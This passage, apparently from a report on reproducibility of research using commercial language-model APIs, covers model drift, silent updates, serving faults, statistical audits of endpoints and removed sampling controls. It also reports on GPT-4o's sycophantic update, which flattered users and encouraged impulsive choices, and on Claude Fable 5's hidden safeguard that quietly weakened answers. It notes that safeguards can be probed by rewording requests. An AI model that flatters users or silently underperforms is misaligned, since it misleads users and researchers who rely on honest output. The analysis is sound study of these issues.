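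In their revision, Chen and colleagues added composites to make up half of the test, and GPT-4's score still fell, from 84% in March to 51% in June. The June version labelled 98.7% of all the numbers composite. If the March version scored the same on primes as before, its overall 84% implies that it correctly labelled about 70% of the composites.

| GPT-4 version | Primes called prime (*p*) | Composites called prime (*q*) | Difference |
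|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | About 30% | About 68 points |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 0.2% | About 2 points |

This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's test, in which the March version recognised hardly any composites. Their result probably differed because they chose harder composites. They used products of two primes and left out every number with a factor below 30, so that a model could not use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The revised set includes numbers such as 4,323, which is divisible by 3, and about 95% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 have a factor below 30. The March version could apparently spot many easy composites and guessed "prime" for the rest. It still got 4,323 wrong, because it divided by 3 correctly but then reported a remainder that does not exist.

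The revised test therefore does show a real drop in performance with that prompt, and a second task suggests the cause. A number is "happy" if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits leads to 1, as with 13 (1 + 9 = 10, then 1 + 0 = 1). When Chen and colleagues asked only for the count of happy numbers, GPT-4 scored 27% in March and 32% in June. When they also told it to think step by step, it scored 83.6% in March but only 35.2% in June, so by then the instruction had almost no effect. Narayanan and Kapoor also reproduced this on the prime-number questions, where the June version answered with a bare yes or no despite the instruction.

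Neither team ruled out that the June version could have done better with another prompt. By October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) had concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence of lost capability, adding that users needed slightly different prompts to get the old performance. Their reading fits the evidence better, and the popular claim that GPT-4 had become less capable is unsupported. The evidence does show that an unchanged prompt could give very different results three months later, which is as damaging as lost capability for anyone repeating a study with its original prompts.

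### Snapshots, aliases and software that does not pin

The two teams could argue from evidence because OpenAI still served the March and June versions under separate names. Chen and colleagues compared them side by side, and in the same month Narayanan and Kapoor tested the same models with new questions. Nobody could have settled a dispute about Codex this way after OpenAI withdrew it.

The study is weaker evidence of secret changes, since the two versions had different dates in their names and nobody had promised that they would behave alike. It shows that when a provider moves an alias to a different model, users' programs receive answers from that model even though their code hasn't changed. A study that sent the same questions to OpenAI's alias chat-latest every day from May to August 2026 could have mixed answers from four models. In its changelog, OpenAI advises customers to use another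 model for finished products, but does not name the snapshot behind the alias or describe how it differs from the previous one.

According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The result of either test alone would have been wrong for the date of the other.

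Version pinning prevents this error because the researcher requests an exact snapshot and records its name, but it does not fix the software that serves the model or the settings used to run it. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing its serving software, and stated that the weights were the same. Pape and colleagues showed with open-weight models that such software can change test scores. Researchers also need to fix every setting they can. OpenAI set GPT-5.5's default reasoning effort to "medium", so a team that switches models without choosing a level may be comparing different defaults as well as different models.

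Many programmers do not pin their software to a dated model version. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists "No Model Version Pinning" among nine code smells in software that calls a language model. Code smells are habits that may not break a program but make trouble more likely later. The paper's detection tool found at least one of the nine in 73.5% of 692 open-source projects, but the share that fail to pin a version may be much lower. The tool also missed more than a quarter of the problems that people found by hand in a sample of files. The projects are general software, and the code behind academic papers may be better or worse. A provider could reduce the problem by using dated model names in its own example code, which many customers copy.

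### Changes that users noticed first

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison was sceptical that GPT-4 had become worse, but he complained in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced* that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here". Two years later, OpenAI admitted a similar problem with its own release notes.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the probable cause to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. The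 update did well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Within six days, a researcher studying "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT could have tested the old model, the new model, the new model with a different system prompt, and the old model again. During the rollout and the reversal, two participants in the same experiment might have used different models at the same moment. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information, and promised to announce even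 subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025 were harder to recognise because the company had not intended any change. Pinning a snapshot did not protect users, because the faults were in the servers and their software. According to InfoQ, one fault sent some requests to the wrong servers. Another corrupted answers from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 between 25 and 28 August, and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September. A third, an error in the software that prepares the model's calculations for Google's processors, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

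The public record was incomplete for weeks. Willison's *9th September 2025* (2025) quoted a status notice that dated the start of one Sonnet 4 fault to 5 August, about five weeks before his post. On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added that one of the faults had also affected Opus 3. A researcher who had used Opus 3 and read only the earlier notice would have wrongly concluded that their results were unaffected. Anthropic published its full technical account on 17 September.

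In spring 2026, users of Claude Code again complained before Anthropic had found the cause, which was a set of three changes. LeadDev dates them to 4 March, 26 March and 16 April, and Anthropic had undone them all by 20 April. More than one change was active for some of that period, which helps explain why the complaints were hard to interpret. Providers may also lose control of their own system prompts. On three occasions in 2025, an altered system prompt shaped the answers that xAI's chatbot Grok gave to users of the social network X. According to Chauvin and colleagues, xAI blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and one on a faulty update.

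### The fields of a useful changelog

The accounts companies publish after an incident contain most of what a researcher needs to decide whether a result is still usable. A changelog could routinely give the same information.

| Field | Why the incidents call for it |
|---|---|
| Exact model names and products affected | Anthropic's later notice added Opus 3 to the affected models |
| Snapshot before and after the change | OpenAI's entries for chat-latest give neither |
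| Part that changed: weights, system prompt, default settings, filters or serving software | OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt one day and its model the next |
| Start and end of the rollout, with a time zone | GPT-4o's update took two days to reach everyone, and about one day to reverse |
| Share of requests affected, by day and hardware platform | The routing fault reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, but only in its worst hour |
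| Expected effects, test results and known limitations | OpenAI promised to explain limitations after the GPT-4o update |
| Reversals and corrections, each as a new dated entry | Researchers need to know what the record said when they relied on it |

A team that ran an experiment on Sonnet 4 on 31 August 2025 could not have known from the model's name alone that anything was wrong. If it also knew the hour and the share of requests affected, it could calculate how much the fault might have affected its results. For example, a fault that reduced accuracy from 90% to 50% on 16% of requests would lower the average to 83.6%. That 6.4-point drop would be enough to reverse a close comparison between two models, but not to explain a thirty-point gap.

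It is safer for a changelog to record every change to the parts listed in the table, with notes on the effects added later, than to record only the changes the provider expects to matter. The narrower approach would have left out the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI misjudged its effect. The full list would be long, but researchers could use software to filter it by model and date and read only the few relevant lines.

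Secrecy is a moderate obstacle. *17th September 2025* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's September account, in which the company says it does not usually share so much technical detail about its infrastructure. A competitor could learn from such an account how the company divides its traffic among different processors. Most of the changelog's fields reveal much less. A provider can state that it updated the weights, for example, without describing the training. The larger obstacle is probably the work of keeping the record complete across many teams. Even a well-kept changelog would omit whatever the provider had not noticed, as Anthropic's would have in August 2025.

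### Comparing two sets of answers

Outsiders can check an endpoint for changes by sending it the same questions on two dates. Even an unchanged model may answer differently each time, so a single changed answer is weak evidence. Researchers therefore collect a set of answers on each date and test whether the two sets differ by more than chance would produce.

Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times in March whether 7,937 is prime, and gets nine "yes" and one "no". In June, the same question gives three "yes" and seven "no". The researcher compares the answers in pairs and counts how often they match:

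D = (matches within March) + (matches within June) − 2 × (matches between March and June)

Of the 45 possible pairs of March answers, 36 match (0.80). Of the 45 pairs of June answers, 24 match (0.53). Of the 100 pairs with one answer from each month, 34 match (0.34). D is therefore 0.80 + 0.53 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.65. If nothing had changed, the labels "March" and "June" would be arbitrary, so the researcher reshuffles them in all 184,756 ways that divide the twenty answers into two groups of ten. D is at least as large in 3,652 of them, or 2%. This is below the usual threshold of 5%, so the researcher concludes that the endpoint has changed.

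With so few answers, the test can easily miss a change. If the June answers had been six "yes" and four "no", 30% of the divisions would have given an equally large D, and the researcher could not have ruled out chance.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed this method for longer answers. Two long answers are almost never identical, so the test counts the positions at which they have the same token or character. In the main experiment, the researchers asked open-weight models to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia and collected an average of ten answers per passage. At the 5% threshold, the test typically detected 77.4% of the distortions they introduced, such as quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save money. It detected a milder form of quantization much less often. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code, even though the test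 passages came from Wikipedia, so test questions need not cover the subject of the change.

They then tested 31 endpoints serving Meta's open-weight Llama models at nine companies in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's released weights. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as another company's model would have. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed any optimisation that could change the answers. Each test cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, but the team told none of the companies about the research before publication.

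### What published audits have found and missed

Most of these methods need a reference to compare the endpoint's answers with. For an open-weight model, researchers can run the original weights. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test that compares each answer with the probabilities the original model assigns to it. For a closed model, only the provider has the original, so outsiders have to compare the endpoint's answers with earlier ones that someone saved.

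Continuous monitoring also has to be cheap. One project that ran a standard set of tests on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues used a method that records the probabilities of a single token every hour, which would cost 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. They estimate that the method of Gao and colleagues would cost $146 a year at the same frequency. In trials on small models, the single-token method could detect even one step of fine-tuning, but it works only where the provider returns token probabilities.

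Its results give some support to dated versions. The 189 endpoints averaged 0.86 suspected changes a year, while OpenAI's had none in a combined 6.9 years of observation. At the average rate, we would expect about six changes in that time, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3% if changes occur independently. OpenAI may have made some changes, since the data are compatible with a rate of up to about 0.4 per endpoint a year.

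When token probabilities are unavailable, researchers can look for prompts on which a model is almost undecided between two answers, because a tiny change to the model may affect which one it gives. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) points out that researchers may have to search for new prompts after each change, and instead proposes a fixed set of ordinary questions for all models.

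Other researchers have had less success with these tests. Cai, Shi and colleagues, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), tried Gao and colleagues' method on providers that secretly replace a model with a cheaper one for some requests. It detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5% of the time, which is no better than chance. They also found large differences between copies of the same model on different serving software, and concluded that such tests cannot be fully trusted. This is a good reason not to accuse a company of cheating after one positive result. But a change of serving software matters to a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment, so a positive result is still useful to them.

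Faults that affect only some requests are particularly hard to detect. In the prime-number example, suppose an endpoint normally answers "yes" 90% of the time and a fault turns 16% of all answers into "no", reducing the share of "yes" to about 76%. A researcher repeating one question would need roughly 110 answers from each period to have an 80% chance of noticing the change. Even that many answers will not help if the fault peaks for an hour and the researcher tests once a week.

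More frequent testing produces more false alarms. At a threshold of 5%, hourly tests over four months would produce about 140 of them even if nothing changed, so Chauvin and colleagues counted a jump only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above normal. Strict thresholds, however, miss small changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* criticises earlier studies of changing behaviour, including the one by Chen and colleagues, for not stating the smallest change they could have measured. Without that figure, a study that finds no change may only have used too weak a test.

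A provider could also recognise the test questions and keep giving the old answers to them, although getting caught would be embarrassing. In principle, cryptography could prove which model produced an answer. But in 2025 Chauvin and colleagues judged the existing proofs too slow for everyday use, because they took several minutes even for a fairly small model.

More simply, providers could publish sample answers from each snapshot on the day of its release. One hundred answers to each of 25 questions, at 50 tokens each, come to 125,000 tokens, which would cost about $1.50 at the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues used. Anyone could then test the endpoint against these answers years later, including researchers who had never used it before. An independent body could collect a second set of answers to questions it keeps secret, so the provider could not prepare for them.

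## Temperature, token probabilities and fine-tuning withdrawn from commercial APIs

A dated snapshot fixes a model's weights, but researchers also need to control how the provider runs the model and to see enough of what it calculates. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withdrew tools researchers had used for this. On 21 October, Anthropic released a version of its API that no longer accepts the temperature setting or two related ones, top_p and top_k. From May 2026 to January 2027, OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning service, which let customers train its models further on their own examples.

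### The settings that choose the next token

The temperature T affects which token is selected because each token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the token's score. Suppose a political scientist asks a model to label a speech, and three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hostile | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
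| neutral | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| friendly | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

Halving the temperature squares the ratio between any two probabilities. "Hostile" is 2.7 times as likely as "neutral" at a temperature of 1, and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. At 0, the software always picks "hostile". The other two settings, top_k and top_p, remove unlikely tokens before the software picks one. With top_k at 2, it keeps only the two most likely tokens. With top_p at 0.9, it keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%, which in this example is the same two tokens.

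Researchers have often set the temperature to 0 to make labels as repeatable as possible, or raised it to collect more varied answers. Anthropic has gradually withdrawn its three sampling settings, including temperature. It first rejected requests that set any of them to a non-default value on Claude 4.7 or a later model. In the October API version, requests that include any of them fail on every model. The older version still works, and Anthropic promises in *API versions* to preserve existing input settings within a version, so researchers can still set the temperature on Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. But Opus 4.5 retires on 22 January 2027, and Anthropic could retire the other three by mid-February under its tentative dates.

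Old research code may stop working sooner. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, new versions of its programming libraries use the October API by default, so a script that sets the temperature to 0 will fail once someone updates the library. For research, an error is at least better than a setting the provider silently ignores. Anthropic recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead of the temperature setting. Researchers can ask for consistent answers in a prompt, but this changes the scores themselves, and nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

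OpenAI has made a similar change for models that reason before answering. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top_p and requests for token probabilities unless they have switched reasoning off. Developers cannot switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

When customers cannot set sampling values such as temperature, they depend on the provider to report what those values are and whether they change. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that text from three existing models, including Sonnet 4.6, carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies it as machine-written. It added that Sonnet 4.6 might not produce the watermark when a request sets a non-default temperature. Many text watermarks slightly shift the choice of tokens. If Anthropic's does too, a pinned snapshot could begin to choose tokens by a slightly different rule. A provider could publish its sampling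 values and the date of each change with almost no effort.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

Even at a temperature of 0, the same request can produce different answers because of rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different results when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, does the same after adding the second 4, and ends with 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets a total of 1,008 and rounds that up to 1,010.

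Each score a model calculates depends on a huge number of such additions. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can decide which one ranks first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. The two answers then continue from different texts and can become very different.

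This does not explain why the order of additions would change from one request to the next. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that a common explanation, that the many cores of a graphics processor finish their work in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. Its example program multiplies the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and gets exactly the same result each time.

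According to the article, the cause is batching, which means processing many users' requests together. The software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes, so the answer to one customer's request can depend on how busy the server is, which the customer can neither see nor control. Yuan and colleagues give the common explanation, but they varied both the batch size and the hardware, so their results fit either explanation.

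Setting a seed, a number that makes a computer repeat the same random draws, does not help with this problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed removes only the variation that comes from sampling. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes its seed setting as "best effort", without a guarantee, and marks it as deprecated.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the variation by sending Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. It received 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 had Feynman born in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The team then rewrote the three types of operation whose sums depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The test used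 a single prompt, so it shows that the method can work but not how much answers vary in general. Since the answers began identically, a study that asks for one-word labels may see much less variation than one that asks for essays.

Reasoning models are more prone to this variation because they write long texts before they answer. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. On a competition mathematics test, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points. The test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so this is close to a worst case. On a test with 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. When they used 32-bit numbers for the arithmetic instead of the usual 16-bit ones, the standard deviations fell to 0 points on the 30-problem test and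 0.12 points on the 500-problem test.

Repeatable serving takes more computing time. In a Thinking Machines Lab speed test with a smaller model on one processor, the standard software answered 1,000 requests in 26 seconds. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software. The company attributes much of the slowdown to unoptimised code. Many researchers would accept a 60% surcharge, but a provider would be unlikely to accept that slowdown for all its customers. The method also works only while the hardware and software versions stay the same, so a provider would have to keep both for as long as it promised repeatable answers.

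### What token probabilities add to the text

In the labelling example, the model would print "hostile" at temperature 0 whether the probability of that token was 66.5% or 99%. A researcher who can see the probability can send the doubtful speeches to human experts and keep the model's labels for the rest. Without it, the researcher has to treat both labels alike.

Token probabilities also let researchers compare two sentences that the model did not write. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it:

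P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Researchers can use token probabilities to compare "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" with the ungrammatical "The keys to the cabinet is rusty". The first five words are the same, so their probabilities cancel out. If the model gives "are" a probability of 8% and "is" 2%, and then gives "rusty" 0.2% after "are" and 0.1% after "is", the grammatical sentence is eight times as likely. Michaelov and colleagues consider such comparisons the most reliable test of whether a model can produce grammatical text. Asking the model which sentence is correct also tests its ability to answer questions about grammar. This favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, so commercial products may look better than they would in the direct comparison.

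The comparison requires probabilities for text the researcher supplies. OpenAI returns them only for tokens the model generates, along with up to 20 alternatives at each position. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both from the early 2020s, that offered probabilities for any text the user chose. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examines how the numerical effects of batching shift the probabilities. Because of these shifts, researchers should measure a small difference more than once.

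| Models | Temperature | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, until 14 January 2027 | Yes | For the model's own output |
| Claude 4.7 and later | No | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | With the older API version | No |
| Open-weight models on the researcher's own computer | Yes | For any text |

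Google's position is less clear. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) introduced token probabilities for Gemini models on Google's cloud service in July 2025. A developer later complained in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that two preview models had stopped returning them that day and now gave an error. Another user, J_Kvt, wrote in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return them, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did.

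OpenAI's customers have also had to find out by trial and error which models and settings return token probabilities. Users who tested the GPT-5 series in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got some probabilities from GPT-5.1, but only with certain combinations of settings. Providers could easily prevent this confusion by publishing, in machine-readable form, which sampling settings each model accepts and whether it returns token probabilities, as Anthropic already does for reasoning modes and tools.

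For reasoning models, however, token probabilities would be less useful. Suppose a model's hidden reasoning favours answer A in 70% of runs and answer B in 30%, and the model then gives the favoured answer a probability of 99% and the other 1%. One request may show 99% for A, but across all runs the probability of A is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 70%. The researcher still has to run the model many times to find that figure.

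### Copying as a reason to restrict outputs

The usual argument for restricting outputs is that they can help a competitor copy a model. A company can train its own model on another model's answers, and token probabilities make each answer more informative because they also show how likely the alternatives were. Detailed outputs may also reveal something about how a model is built. Michaelov and colleagues link the growing secrecy around commercial models to competition in general. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives copying as its reason for the 2026 changes. Anthropic says the settings it removes "no longer apply to current models", and OpenAI's guide gives no reason.

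The risk that competitors will copy a model is a plausible reason to limit token probabilities, at least for anonymous customers who send millions of requests. It hardly justifies removing temperature, since a competitor can train on answers produced at the default setting. It is also a weak reason to withhold token probabilities from small studies. A linguist who compares 1,000 pairs of sentences needs 2,000 numbers, far fewer than anyone would need to train a competing model.

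Some of Anthropic's other restrictions may have the same purpose, though the company does not say so. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the service may decline requests to reproduce that model's internal reasoning in the answer. Anthropic has also tied the hidden reasoning of its recent models to the customer's account. If a team uses its own account to continue another team's saved conversation with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the API drops the earlier reasoning before passing the conversation to the model, and the request still succeeds. The team may think it is repeating the original experiment when the model is working from a different input. Rerunning the conversation from the beginning would be safer. Anthropic already offers a test feature that reports dropped reasoning when a conversation moves between models, and it could make such reports standard.

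### The end of self-serve fine-tuning at OpenAI

Researchers use fine-tuning to teach a model their own labelling scheme and to study how training affects behaviour. They can train two copies of one model on different examples, keep everything else the same, and attribute any difference in behaviour to the examples. Prompting cannot replace this kind of experiment because prompts do not change the model's weights.

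Since 7 May 2026, OpenAI has refused new fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never used the service. On 2 July, it extended this refusal to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The 60-day rule is hard on academics, who may leave a model unused for months while they write or wait for reviews. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will also be unable to create new jobs.

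Existing fine-tuned models will shut down when their base models do, so a GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on the last possible day will work for only nine days, until 14 January. Customers cannot download the weights of these models, so others cannot rebuild a model even if the team that made it publishes its training examples.

OpenAI gave its remaining customers eight months' notice, which is long by its standards, but gave new users none. Researchers can still fine-tune open-weight models, which are a good substitute for studying how training affects language models in general, but not for checking a published result about GPT-4.1.

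### How many runs a result needs

Without these controls, researchers can still repeat their runs, as Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend. Yuan and colleagues recommend the same when resources allow, and they also suggest reporting the average answer length. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) also recommends saving the raw outputs and reporting the model version, settings and date.

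If a model answers "yes" with probability *p*, the number of runs needed to estimate *p* to within a margin *h*, with 95% confidence, is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h²

For *p* = 0.5 and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or 385 runs.

| True share of "yes" | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 runs | 385 runs | 2,401 runs |
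| 90% | 35 runs | 139 runs | 865 runs |

A researcher who does not know *p* in advance should plan for 50%, which requires the most runs. At Claude Opus 5.5's half-price rate for requests that can wait, 385 runs with 300 tokens of input and 1,000 of output each would cost about $4. If the provider returned token probabilities, the researcher could get *p* from a single request to a model without hidden reasoning.

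A test with many questions needs fewer runs of each question because the random errors partly cancel out. Suppose the test has 500 questions and *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the chance of a correct answer, averages 0.1. One run of each question gives a score with a margin of 2.8 points. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes 3,842 runs, or about eight per question, and costs about $42 at the same prices. This margin covers only the variation from repeating the same 500 questions. A claim about other questions needs a larger test rather than more runs. The formula also assumes that the model stays the same and that the runs are independent, so it is sensible to pin a snapshot and spread the runs over several days.

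Repeated runs at the default temperature do not reproduce an older study done at temperature 0. If the right one-word answer has a probability of 60% on every question, a model scores 100% at temperature 0 and averages 60% at temperature 1, however many runs the researcher adds. Taking the most common answer to each question comes closer to the old method. With two possible answers at 60% and 40%, it takes about 65 runs for the likelier one to be the most common 95% of the time. This does not work for long answers, since two runs rarely produce the same text. However, the 60% average better describes what ordinary customers get, and a single run at temperature 0 would not have shown the model's uncertainty.

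Sampling is of little use for estimating the probability of unlikely text. To have a 95% chance of seeing a token with a probability of 0.1% at least once, a researcher needs 2,995 runs. A sentence of 15 tokens, each with a probability of 10%, has a probability of one in a quadrillion, so nobody could compare the probabilities of two such sentences by sampling.

### What a research interface could restore

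A provider could restore most of these tools for researchers without reopening them to every customer. To let researchers compare sentences, it would only have to accept two texts and return the total probability of each. It could limit the number of comparisons per project so that a competitor would have little to copy. For reasoning models, it would also have to offer a mode with reasoning off. OpenAI already accepts temperature and token probabilities in that mode on some GPT-6 models, so supporting them probably takes little work.

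A provider may not need the slower software to make answers repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a server returns the same output whenever it receives exactly the same set of requests. A provider could therefore run a research job at a quiet time, in fixed batches kept separate from other requests, and rerun it the same way later. The researcher would wait longer for the answers, and the provider would have to record the batches and keep the same hardware and software.

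Fine-tuning would be harder to bring back. The provider would have to keep an older snapshot and its training software working. It would also have to screen customers' training examples or restrict the service to approved researchers, because customers could use the examples to weaken a model's safeguards. An easier option is for the provider to rerun the training jobs behind published studies on request and release the outputs, for as long as the underlying snapshot exists.

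## Claude Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research in June 2026

Anthropic's October API returns an error when a request sets the temperature, so the researcher at least knows that the setting did not work. But when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its safeguards weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI without notifying the users. After heavy criticism, the company announced the next day that it would make the safeguards visible, but it kept the restriction.

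### A paragraph in the system card

Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but it has extra safeguards. Anthropic's launch announcement described three of these safeguards, which covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by collecting its answers. All three used classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. If a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice.

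The announcement left out a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic described in the model's 319-page system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests. The safeguard applied to "frontier LLM development", or work on the most capable language models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train a model across many processors. Fable 5 would still answer such requests itself, but less effectively, and users would not be able to see the difference. Anthropic has since replaced the original passage, which Willison (2026) quoted.

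The passage named three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text before it reaches the model. Steering vectors are numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal calculations to shift its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of additional weights, which the provider can switch on for selected requests. Version pinning is little help with any of these methods, because the same model name covers both the ordinary system and the weakened one.

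Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that many people on social media were confident the real share was much higher. Outsiders could not check either claim.

The launch announcement was also misleading on this point. It said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without falling back to another model, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5. But the hidden safeguard caused no fallback, so a session it had weakened would have counted among the 95%. Anthropic did, however, disclose the safeguard in a paragraph of the system card, without which outsiders might never have learned of it.

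### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard

Anthropic had separate reasons for restricting these requests and for hiding the restriction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company is worried about speeding up AI development, especially by developers with weaker safeguards than its own, although it is unsure how severe this risk is. Its terms of service already forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models, but the terms alone would not stop people willing to break them. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson also cited national security. For example, Anthropic did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips.

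Anthropic explained the concealment in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. It said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. According to the statement, a hidden safeguard could be narrower, produce very few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake) and be ready sooner.

If each blocked request produces a notice, someone can probe the safeguard by rewording the request until the notice disappears. To stop this, the provider has to block a wider range of wordings, including more harmless ones. A hidden safeguard gives both that person and honest researchers much less information. Anthropic called its choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

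The visible version seems to have worked better than Anthropic feared. When announcing it, a company spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives. By September 2026, Anthropic listed the AI development classifier among its classifiers with the lowest false positive rates. This suggests that the visible safeguard became reasonably precise within three months, but Anthropic has not published the classifier's false positive rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many legitimate requests it still blocks.

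Anthropic could also have told customers later which of their requests had received weakened answers, since it keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days for safety monitoring. The delay would have slowed attempts to probe the limits, and researchers could still have removed the affected answers before publication. But a delayed notice would not have helped an engineer who had already acted on a bad answer, so an immediate notice is better for most users.

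### Objections to the concealment and to the restriction

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, objected mainly to Anthropic hiding the limits. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, and asked why it had not built one for AI research. He argued that a model that becomes less capable without notifying its user is itself misaligned, and said he could no longer trust Fable 5 for his own work. After the reversal, he wrote that Anthropic had addressed a key concern but had not fully restored trust.

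Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called it "shockingly hostile" to weaken answers about machine learning without telling the user, according to DevOps.com's *Anthropic reverses course on hidden AI restrictions following developer backlash*. He also thought the policy would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Mowshowitz reports that Ball considered Anthropic's other safeguards crude but basically necessary.

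Mowshowitz defended the restriction but objected to hiding it. He argued that a hidden safeguard affects everyone who thinks it might have affected them, so one that touches 0.03% of requests but makes users suspicious of 3% does more damage than a visible one that stops 0.3%. He also pointed out that every AI company already limits some answers invisibly through training. However, those limits are part of the model that everyone tests. Anthropic's hidden safeguard changed the model only for certain requests, so a test on one subject could mislead researchers about the model's performance on another.

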